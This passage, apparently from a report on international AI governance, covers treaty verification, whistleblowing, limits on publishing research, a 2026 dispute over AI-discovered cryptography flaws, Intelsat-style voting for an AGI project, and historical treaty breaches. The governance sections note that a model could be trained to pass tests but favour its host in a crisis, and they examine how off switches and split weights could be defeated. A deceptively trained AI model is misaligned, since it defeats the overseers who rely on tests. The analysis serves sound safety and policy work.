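If the second object is a fake that lets 750 neutrons through at that point, the total will be 1,150. Chance alone would usually change the total by only about 30, so the difference stands out. The host could try to hide it by adding only 250 marks to that detector. But the host has to prepare both banks of detectors before the inspectors decide which one goes behind which object. Half the time, the inspectors will put the altered bank behind the real warhead, where it will show 850. A cheating host therefore has only about one chance in a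 thousand of passing ten tests.

Researchers showed in 2016 that the method could tell small metal cubes apart. It proves only that two objects match, so it can't verify a warhead unless the reference warhead is real.

Computer scientists call this a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces somebody of a claim without revealing anything else. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses one to warn of an attack without explaining how to carry it out. The researchers had designed a more efficient circuit for a future quantum computer to attack the kind of cryptography that protects Bitcoin. They kept the circuit secret but proved that it was of a stated size and did the central calculation correctly on nine thousand random inputs. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have had about one chance in eight thousand of passing.

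A party can also commit to a fact now and reveal it later. It publishes a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a document that would change if anyone altered the document. A state could use one to commit to a list of hidden sites before opening them one at a time. It would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, or others could guess likely entries and compare their fingerprints. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, left out the random number in November 2026 when he posted a hash of an unpublished Anthropic paper's title. Someone had worked out the title by the next morning, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

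An AI developer could publish a hash of its model's weights and let inspectors run agreed tests on a sealed computer. The computer would check that the weights matched the hash and release only the test results. Both sides would have to trust the computer. Like any check on a declared object, this could not rule out undeclared ones, so inspectors would learn nothing about any other models the developer had.

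### People who report violations

When a state secretly violates a treaty, somebody usually knows about it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project in 1944 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, proposed using this knowledge through citizen reporting. A treaty banning nuclear weapons would require every state to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority, so that doing so would no longer count as treason.

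The strength of relying on insiders to report violations is that a large secret project has many potential informers. Suppose a forbidden project employs 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 87%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. It also falls to 18% if each person's chance stays at 1% but the project needs only 20 people because AI systems do most of the work.

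Fear is a serious obstacle to reporting violations, even in democracies. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear plant at Dimona. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. In a dictatorship, the police can threaten an informer's family as well. The Soviet biological weapons programme had run for more than a decade before one of its senior scientists defected and the West learned how large it was. A government that planned to cheat could pass Rotblat's law and still arrest anyone who used it.

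Informers can also lie. An Iraqi who had fled to Germany described mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his account to justify invading Iraq in 2003. He later admitted that he had invented them. An informer's report should therefore be enough to start an inspection but not to punish anyone. An agreement could make reporting safer by letting people contact the inspectors anonymously and offering them and their families asylum. It could also give inspectors the right to interview staff alone, which would at least make every interview a risk for a government with something to hide.

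### Limits on publishing research

Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous results to themselves. In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite absorbed few neutrons and so would work in a reactor. They withheld the measurement. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a worse result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project.

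A halt in publication can itself reveal secret work. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union do the same.

For AI, the MIRI draft treaty would restrict certain research as well as its publication. It would also have each country set up a secure way for scientists to report forbidden results they came across by accident. Restricting the research itself is harsher than banning only publication, but more likely to slow the race. A company that could not publish a method could still use it, so a publication ban alone would hold back universities and smaller companies while the leading companies carried on.

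Either restriction would do serious harm to science. A method that lets a company train a stronger chatbot on the same chips may also let a hospital train a diagnostic model it could not otherwise afford. Outsiders find errors that a company's own staff miss, and people who study how to control AI need to know how companies train it. The people deciding what to restrict might also favour their own country's firms, and their decisions would be hard to challenge because the papers would be secret.

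A narrow restriction on publication seems more defensible. It could cover listed types of results that would greatly speed up a violator's work, and expire after a year unless scientists from several countries agreed to renew it. It would still only delay violators, particularly if AI systems in different countries could make the same discovery independently.

### The cryptography dispute of 2026

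AI companies faced this problem in 2026, when their models began finding flaws in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack made HAWK's smallest version about 67 million times easier to break, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the American standards process the next day. No production systems used HAWK yet, so publishing the attack did little harm and kept a weak scheme out of use.

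The next discoveries were weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found them separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

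The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine their AI cryptography research to small teams that coordinated with it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The two companies appear to be continuing the research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

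*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports withholding details while people repair their systems but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. Shafi Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports her argument. The NSA's fear of theft is also reasonable, but it is a stronger reason to guard the results than to leave the flaws undiscovered.

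On 2 December the government urged organisations to replace their cryptography faster, but did not name the algorithms in which the companies had found flaws. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this caused panic and could lead to a rushed and expensive upgrade. Outside experts who knew the details had reportedly promised to keep them secret. Withholding the names also kept little secret. By that evening the software developer Filippo Valsorda had looked at which algorithms the NSA wanted people to abandon and inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used type. The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from one of these curves.

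America's allies were in the same position as the public. European officials had to assess the risk and calm people down without reliable information, according to a Politico report relayed in Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*. Foreign governments also could not know whether the NSA was withholding details so that people had time for repairs or so that it could read their messages in the meantime. Soghoian thinks the American process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws favours secrecy and probably does not cover flaws in the mathematics.

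An international agreement could require companies to warn of a serious weakness without immediately revealing how to exploit it. A company that found one would tell a technical contact in every member state which system to replace, and the public would hear by a fixed date. The method of attack could stay secret for longer, and a zero-knowledge proof might convince doubters that the attack was real without revealing it. Attackers would still learn from the warning where to look, and it would come too late to protect messages they had already intercepted and stored.

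### Secrets inside a shared project

A shared AI project would have to keep its model weights from outsiders while convincing members that the host country was not misusing them. The atomic bomb project, in which Britain was a junior partner, failed on both counts.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. In August 1946, after a spy scandal, Congress passed a law that largely ended the sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. Congress did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had signed a secret agreement in 1943 to share the work. A few months after the law passed, Britain decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The British had other motives, including prestige, but countries that are denied the results of a joint project have a reason to start their own.

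Members of an AI project would need to see how the model was trained. The host could train it to behave well in tests but favour the host's government in a crisis, and inspectors who only questioned the finished model might never notice. Inspectors would have to examine the training data, watch the training as it happened and keep hashes of the records so that nobody could alter them later without being detected.

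None of this requires them to take the weights home. The project could keep its newest models on a separate network and limit how much data leaves it. If only a gigabyte could leave each day, enough for reports and test results, a thief would need nearly three years to send out a terabyte of weights. Inspectors could see everything inside the building but would not be allowed to carry storage devices in or out.

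Training methods are harder to protect, because inspectors would remember what they had seen. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union what he knew about the design of the atomic bomb. Each member should therefore send only a few inspectors, with wide access. The project should also assume that its members' governments will eventually learn its methods.

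## Dividing votes, control and benefits

A shared agency needs the leading power as a member, because otherwise it is just another competitor in the race. That power will expect influence to match what it contributes. But if it can decide everything, the other members are paying for a national project they don't control.

Early international organisations usually required unanimity because governments believed that outvoting a state violated its sovereignty. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, technical unions began to decide by majority in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Unanimity was impractical, the unions' powers were narrow, and the experts who ran them minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. An AI agency would also be technical, but its powers might be much broader.

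### Intelsat's opening terms

Intelsat used *weighted voting*, in which members have unequal shares of the votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), President Kennedy committed the United States to a global communications satellite system in 1961 without first consulting other countries. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites and wanted to reach developing countries with them. Officials also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress authorized a new private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with foreign partners.

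European governments considered building a rival system, but they lacked the technology and instead negotiated as a bloc. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to balance them. In August 1964 the parties agreed on temporary terms and promised to negotiate lasting ones.

Each Intelsat member's votes matched its share of the investment. Negotiators based the shares mainly on long-distance telephone traffic forecasts for 1968, according to an American paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. They also counted long-distance calls within a country, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, and this raised the American share.

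| | Opening share | Share if newcomers took the most they could |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| European members | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Newcomers | 0% | 17.0% |

Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1%, which is probably a slip. The official text, published in Britain as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0%, and its nineteen shares add up to 100%. New members could take up to 17% in total, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion. That would have reduced the American share from 61% to 50.6%, close to the minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports. Starting from 60.1%, the United States would have fallen to 49.9% and lost its majority.

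Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could make them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed a *supermajority*, a required share of votes larger than half. They included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges and the terms for new members. The required share was at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5% at the start.

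The other members together had only 39% of the votes, so they could not pass anything important without the United States. But the United States also needed 12.5 points from them. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the Europeans could block an important decision if they all voted against it.

For some decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the members did not agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. A united Europe could therefore delay a launch for two months, but it could not stop one that those three countries and the United States supported.

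New members could have weakened Europe further. If they had taken the full 17%, the United States could have found 12.5 points without any European votes. The Europeans had some protection, because approving the terms for admitting new members always required the full 12.5 points.

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The voting rules probably still mattered, since a government that expects to lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand. The United States also had power that did not depend on votes. COMSAT represented it on the governing committee and also managed the system. Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979.

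### How the United States lost its majority

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969. Negotiations over its lasting terms also began that year. The United States had proposed in an October 1967 paper that no member hold more than 50% of the votes and that all substantive decisions require two thirds.

The final terms, set out in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), went further and barred any governor on the board from casting more than 40% of the votes. The other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. The agreement came into force in February 1973.

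If the board had 20 governors and the American governor had 40% of the votes, the United States needed at least three other governors with another 26.7% between them to pass a measure. It also needed three allies to block one, because any 17 governors could overrule the other three. Under its own 1967 proposal, the United States could have blocked any substantive decision alone.

The agreement also created an assembly in which each country had one vote. The assembly could amend the treaty and make recommendations, but the board ran the satellites. COMSAT stopped managing the system in 1979.

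Intelsat lost its near-monopoly to national and regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. By then it had done what the United States wanted from it. A rival Soviet system, Intersputnik, began in 1971 and stayed small.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will share control of a valuable technology, and even accept a smaller share later, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. Armed forces had their own satellites, so the United States could lose a vote in Intelsat without endangering itself. A government that expected AGI to decide its future would have much more reason to keep its majority, especially if its lead was growing.

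European governments expected to bargain better later, as their own technology improved, whereas the allies' position could weaken over time. Forethought points out that the United States now depends on Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chip factories, but might not once it owns enough chips to develop AGI. Allies might therefore do best to secure their rights before the project starts, instead of relying on a promise to renegotiate.

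### The veto as the price of membership

Great powers have demanded more than a large share of the votes when their security is at stake. At Dumbarton Oaks, near the end of the Second World War, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China outlined a United Nations with a Security Council that would give the great powers a special position. The Council now needs nine of fifteen votes to make a substantive decision, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it.

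In a research note on the making of the UN Charter, van der Merwe and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a veto of this kind was close to inevitable. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and Congress made clear that it would not accept the new organisation without an American veto. The Soviet Union would then need one too. Governments also expected the United Nations to command serious military forces, which made the power to block their use more important.

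Other parts of the arrangement depended more on chance. France became the fifth permanent member largely because Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence, and the French had to be persuaded to accept the seat. The Charter also did not fully settle which questions were procedural and therefore exempt from the veto. Within a few years the Soviet Union was using its veto on matters other than war and peace, such as countries' applications to join the UN.

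Many smaller countries disliked the veto from the beginning. According to the Stimson Center's *UN Charter Day Discussion*, Australia and most Latin American countries regarded it as a temporary measure to be tested for ten years and expected a review conference in 1955 to abandon it. That conference never took place. All five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter, so any one of them can block the veto's removal.

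A veto also protects its holder from punishment. The Lowy Institute's *Actually, the UN is broken* argues that the veto becomes a "mechanism of impunity" when permanent members use it to shield their own breaches of the Charter. An AI agency would have the same problem if its strongest member could block enforcement against itself.

The harm a veto does depends on what happens if nobody agrees. Deadlock in the Security Council can let a war continue, but deadlock over a new AI training run would leave the world with the models it already had. A cautious agency could therefore require a large majority to start a dangerous training run but let a minority pause one. It would still need a way to stop that minority from using pauses to extract concessions on other subjects.

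### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 Forethought published a plan for an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", with a plain-English draft of its treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Other countries could invest and join later.

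| Owner | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not specified |
| Other investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

The organisation would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI development at first. Forethought accepts that drawback because a large lead would let the project slow down later, at the most dangerous moments.

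Members would need the organisation's permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations. They would also have to let it check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The organisation could change the threshold as it learned more about AI and as training became more efficient.

Each country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have well under 1% and so no seat.

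### Counting the votes

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone. For major decisions, it would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include choosing the AI company, setting limits on the AI's goals and rules, and deciding when to release a model or its weights.

The nine founders would have 67% of the votes, just above the two thirds they need. If they all agreed on a decision, the remaining 33% could not block it, even if China bought the entire 23% on sale. But if even one founder with more than a third of a percentage point voted against a decision, the United States would need votes from outside the group to pass it.

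This calculation assumes that every share carries a vote. But companies and individuals would have no votes, so the American percentage of the votes would rise as these investors bought more of the project. Forethought does not specify whether the two thirds refers to all shares or only to voting shares. The table shows what would happen if only voting shares counted.

| Shares without votes | Voting shares left | American share of the votes |
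|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52.0% |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 90% | 57.8% |
| The whole 23% on sale | 77% | 67.5% |
| Both | 67% | 77.6% |

If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself. If the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes either, companies would need to buy only 12% for this to happen. In both cases, a rule meant to give allies a say would have no effect.

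Requiring six founders to agree separately would still protect them, because the United States would have to persuade five others. But the draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments. The United States could therefore end up able to rewrite the treaty alone.

The omission may well be an oversight, and the drafters could easily restore the requirement. Requiring two thirds of all shares would also prevent the United States from deciding alone. However, if companies bought the whole 23% and countries in good standing had no votes, only the founders' 67% would be left to vote. Any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could then block a major decision.

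Another weakness would remain, because the draft makes deploying a model a major decision but not training one. Adopting a general safety policy would take two thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could decide when to train the next model. A model can be dangerous before it is deployed, so the allies would be better protected if starting a large training run also required their agreement. Enforcement also needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States could always block action against itself.

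### Off switches and split models

A voting rule works only if the strongest member obeys it. Forethought therefore wants to give the other founders some physical control. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to off switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

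Cryptographers already know how to divide a key this way. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each country knows one other point on the line. Any two countries can draw the line and find the key, but a single country learns nothing because lines through its point could cross the axis at any height. For a rule of six out of nine, the project would replace the line with a curve that can only be drawn from six points.

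Splitting the weights would protect a stored model better than one in use. The project has to decrypt a model to run it normally, and whoever controls the building might then copy it. Forethought wants to split the weights only if doing so proves technically feasible.

Off switches have a similar problem, because the host country could cut the cable that carries the signal. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests reversing the arrangement, so that computers keep running only while enough countries send them signed messages. Cutting the cable would then stop the computers. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could also stop them by staying silent, but no single country could do so by withholding its own message. The host might still replace the parts that check the messages, so the allies would need to know how long that would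 take.

If the United States had already copied the model, it might need only the chips on its own territory. The allies could still refuse to supply more chip-making equipment, close their markets or threaten sabotage. Those threats would be most useful before the project built AGI, so a safeguard that only delayed a seizure by a few weeks might come too late.

### What the others would receive

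Intelsat's members earned a return on their investment and could use Intelsat-funded inventions in the satellite system without paying royalties. When bids were similar in quality, price and speed, Intelsat was supposed to spread contracts among members roughly in proportion to their investment. Under the permanent terms, every user paid the same rate for the same type of service.

Charging every country the same prices helped poor countries but contributed to Intelsat's decline. When competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to lower its prices, it had to lower them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The United States also had less reason to pay for goodwill after the Cold War ended. A promise to share benefits is less secure if it depends on a rivalry that may end.

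The AGI plan offers benefits to countries that do not join, provided they stay in "good standing". They would have to prove that they were not training models above the threshold without permission, and avoid cyberattacks and other aggression against members. In return they would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, part of the profits and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these non-members' sovereignty. Countries that broke the conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

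Half of the 10% reserved for these countries would be split equally among them, and the other half in proportion to population. Suppose the project made and paid out $1 trillion in profit a year, and 190 countries qualified. Each would receive about $260 million from the equal half and about $6 per inhabitant from the other. A country of 100,000 people would get roughly $2,600 per person, while a country of 1.4 billion would get a little over $6. Large poor countries would probably gain more from cheap access to AI than from this income.

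They could also lose both. Whether a country is in good standing is a major decision, and most of these countries would have little or no influence on it. They also could not enforce the promise about sovereignty against a project with superintelligence.

China is the most important outsider. The plan invites it to invest, but Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. Taiwan is not a founder either, despite its chip factories, because including it would make China less likely to join. China would have to give up independent frontier training for a minority stake in a US-controlled project. The Soviet Union refused a much less demanding offer when it stayed out of Intelsat.

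Forethought concedes that such a small group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but argues that it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. A small group could also negotiate faster. In the 1960s, the United States avoided negotiating through the United Nations, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would demand one vote each.

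Even nine governments might be slow to decide. The plan reduces this problem by letting the United States make routine decisions, but that weakens the protection the other eight get from joining. Adding more governments would also give spies more places to look for the project's secrets. Forethought suggests giving a few founders full technical access and everyone else less. This would make leaks less likely, but later members could do little to check what they were paying for.

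### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom's alternative is an ordinary company instead of a new international body. Anyone in the world could buy shares in it, including foreign governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The company would obey the laws of its host country, probably the United States, which could stop it from releasing an unsafe product. There could be one such company or several. Bostrom is not strongly convinced of the idea but wants people to be able to compare it with the others.

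The main attraction of using a company is that company law already exists and investors understand it. A treaty organisation might take years to set up, and nobody could be sure how it would behave under pressure. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to oppose a government takeover, and rivals could buy part of the leading project instead of trying to beat or sabotage it.

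Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide probably scores between 0.90 and 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

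The difference between these two very unequal arrangements is small, and it is a poor measure of control. Bostrom suggests that some shares could carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. If 1% of the shares had a thousand votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes. Limiting a country's ownership would not prevent it from dominating the company unless the limit also applied to votes.

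Founders and early investors would gain the most, which is hard to defend if their companies have made the world more dangerous. Governments could tax their profits heavily and spend the money on everyone else. But very high taxes would amount to the confiscation the plan promises to avoid, and foreigners would depend on the host government to set a rate that was fair to them.

Seizure by a government is the greater danger. Bostrom acknowledges that a government may find an AI company easier to nationalise than an arms manufacturer, because the AI company employs few people and may get the blame for job losses. To discourage seizure, the company could keep data centres and model weights in several countries, and governments could sign treaties protecting investors. These measures would give a government more to lose by seizing the company, but one that believed AGI would make it supreme might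 gladly accept the loss.

Foreign investors would also be in a weaker position than the founders of Intelsat for AGI, who could refuse to decrypt a stored model. Bostrom accepts that the chance to buy shares is not enough today to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent. A Chinese fund with 20% of the shares would profit if the company succeeded, but China would still have to build its own models if the American government restricted exports of the company's best ones.

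## Preparing for violations

Any party to these agreements may break its promises, so the drafters have to decide beforehand how the others will respond. Sometimes the others only need to stop cooperating, because a cheater that values future benefits loses more from that than it gained by cheating.

### When retaliation is enough

In the race described at the start, a state gets 5 by racing alone, 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose two states face that choice every year. Each holds back until it catches the other cheating, then races every year after that. Each values a payoff next year at *d* times the same payoff this year, where *d* is somewhat less than 1.

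A state that cheats for *k* years before its rival responds gets 5 in each of those years and 1 in every year afterwards. If *T* is the payoff from cheating alone, *R* the payoff from joint restraint and *P* the payoff from open racing, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*dᵏ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With these payoffs, the right side is one half. If *d* is 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30. Cheating is worth 28.7 if it lasts six years and 30.9 if it lasts seven, so restraint is the better choice if the rival responds within six years.

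The parties can allow themselves more time if they agree on a harsher penalty. The last column of the table shows the effect of sanctions that cut a caught cheater's payoff from 1 a year to −3.

| Weight on next year (*d*) | Years of cheating that restraint survives | With the harsher penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 27 |

Fearon (1998) derives an equivalent condition in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* and adds that uneven agreements are harder to enforce. If the benefits of restraint were split 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 3, the state getting 2 would be tempted to cheat unless its rival could respond within two years. A strong state that insists on an uneven deal therefore needs much better inspectors.

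### When one breach could decide everything

This reasoning assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Fearon notes that this assumption can fail in civil wars, because a faction that seizes the government may eliminate its opponents before they can punish it. A state that secretly built a decisive technology could do the same to its rivals.

The parties need to detect a breach and stop it within the violator's breakout time. Suppose inspectors take one month to find a violation, governments take two to agree on a response, and the response takes six to work. Nine months is fast enough if the violator needs a year, but far too slow if it already has 100,000 advanced AI chips and needs to run them for only 12 days.

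The chance of stopping the violator also has to be high. If a successful breach is worth 20 a year for ever and *d* is still 0.9, winning is worth 200 in total, compared with 30 for restraint and 10 for being stopped and returning to an open race. Cheating is worth less than restraint on average only if the chance of being stopped exceeds 89%. A larger prize would require an even higher chance.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with nuclear deterrence. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a one in ten chance of disarming the enemy, and retaliation would inflict a loss of 100 on the attacker. Leaving aside a fixed cost, victory would have to be worth more than 900 to justify the attack, and doubling the loss from retaliation would double that threshold. In the paper's model of the AGI race, nobody can credibly threaten to retaliate after the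 other side has won. Waiting also doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe gives neither side more reason to wait. An agreement would have to change this by making each side's restraint conditional on the other's and ensuring that either could stop the other in time.

### How Germany evaded the 1919 limits

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men from March 1920, down from a wartime total that the historian Johnson puts at more than five million. Germany could not have military aircraft, tanks, submarines or poison gas. It had to abolish conscription and recruit soldiers for twelve years at a time, so that it could not quickly train a large reserve. It also had to keep its forces out of the Rhineland, which covered the land west of the Rhine and a strip 50 kilometres wide east of it.

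Allied commissions for land, sea and air checked Germany's compliance. They had access to the whole country and could demand any documents they needed, and Germany paid their costs. The US State Department's *Armament, munitions and material* reports that Germany handed over about six million rifles and carbines and 130,000 machine guns. These figures come from a speech Hitler made in 1935 to justify rearming, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But inspectors did oversee the destruction of an enormous quantity of weapons.

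Hidden weapons were harder to find. UNIDIR's *From Versailles to Baghdad* (2023), a United Nations institute's study of disarmament after wars, lists inaccurate data and uncooperative German authorities among the inspectors' problems. According to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925), an Allied report published in June 1925 accused Germany of obstructing the inspectors, hiding arms and giving young people military training.

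Some of Germany's most useful violations of the Treaty of Versailles took place abroad. In 1922 the German military began moving banned arms production to secret sites in the Soviet Union, according to the American defence website War on the Rocks. The Soviet Union had not signed the treaty and also wanted to overturn the postwar order. From 1925 the Germans trained airmen at Lipetsk, south of Moscow. They later set up a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas. In return, the Soviets got German training and technology.

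The Lipetsk school trained only about 120 fighter pilots before it closed in 1933, but they could teach others. At home, army commanders likewise trained ordinary soldiers to lead, so that a force of 100,000 could supply the officers and sergeants for a much larger one. Germany kept its army roughly within the limit while shortening the time it would need to expand beyond it.

The *Manchester Guardian* exposed some of the cooperation with the Soviet Union in December 1926. According to the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, the Allies agreed that same month to withdraw their inspectors, who left on 31 January 1927. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French commander who headed the Allied military committee, certified that Germany had fully disarmed. TIME's *Momentous Transition*, written that winter, reported that this was untrue and that Foch knew it, but the magazine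 still approved because it thought Germany had disarmed enough to keep France safe.

That was a reasonable judgement of German strength in 1927, but it left nobody checking whether the situation changed. The Council of the League of Nations could order an investigation by majority vote but never did.

### Why nobody acted in 1935 and 1936

By 1935 the Allies no longer needed inspectors to discover German violations. In March Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription for an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy protested together, and the League condemned the breach. In June Britain signed an agreement letting Germany build a navy up to 35% the size of Britain's, far above the 1919 limit. The British thought a limit that Germany might accept was better than one it was already ignoring. But the agreement rewarded the breach and angered the French,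 whom Britain had not consulted.

German troops entered the Rhineland on 7 March 1936. France had a much stronger army, but its generals had no plan for a small, quick operation and told ministers that France would have to mobilise on a large scale. A French election was weeks away. British ministers did not want to fight over Germans moving troops into their own country, and Italy had fallen out with Britain and France over its invasion of Ethiopia. The League Council agreed that Germany had broken its obligations but took no further action.

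Until 1930, the Allies had a milder penalty than invasion. Their troops had occupied the Rhineland after the war, and the treaty tied their departure to German compliance. In January 1925 they refused to leave the area around Cologne on schedule because Germany had not disarmed. They left a year later, after Germany had met enough of their demands. But the last troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early, so by 1936 the Allies could no longer punish Germany by staying and would have had to invade.

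France and Britain had time to respond, since Germany did not go to war until 1939. But each breach seemed too small to justify a war, and the two countries were unwilling to use any smaller penalty. Many people in Britain also thought the treaty was unfair. It had presented German disarmament as a first step towards general disarmament, which never happened, and Hitler used this as an excuse for breaking the treaty.

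### How the victors treated France after 1815

After Napoleon's final defeat, the victorious powers gave France more reason to comply. The peace treaty of November 1815 required France to pay 700 million francs and accept an occupying army of 150,000 men for up to five years, though the allies would consider ending the occupation after three. On the day they signed the treaty, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia also renewed their promise to act together if France threatened the settlement.

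France arranged to pay its war indemnity with loans from foreign banks. At the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, the allies agreed to withdraw their troops that November and invited France to join their meetings as a great power. They also secretly renewed their alliance against France. France could therefore expect a reward for complying and a united response if it went back to war.

The Congress of Vienna redrew Europe's borders in 1814 and 1815, and its settlement kept the great powers from fighting one another until the Crimean War began in 1853. This was partly because the allies treated France generously, but they had also restored a king who owed them his throne, and every government feared another revolution. Germany was also rewarded in the 1920s, including with a permanent seat on the League of Nations Council in 1926. But its arms limits had no end date, and Britain and France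 were much less united behind them than the allies had been behind the Vienna settlement.

### North Korea's bomb

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 the IAEA referred the case to the Security Council.

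In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. American planners believed this could start a war in which North Korean artillery would kill huge numbers of people in and around Seoul. The two governments instead agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

The freeze lasted about eight years and probably prevented North Korea from making many bombs. In 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the bargain collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

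Other countries had 14 years between discovering the violation and the test. They failed to prevent the test because military action looked too dangerous and China, which feared its neighbour's collapse, would not support severe sanctions. An agreement can pass the breakout test only if its members are willing to carry out the planned response, and a violator may be able to deter them with a threat.

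### The Iran nuclear deal

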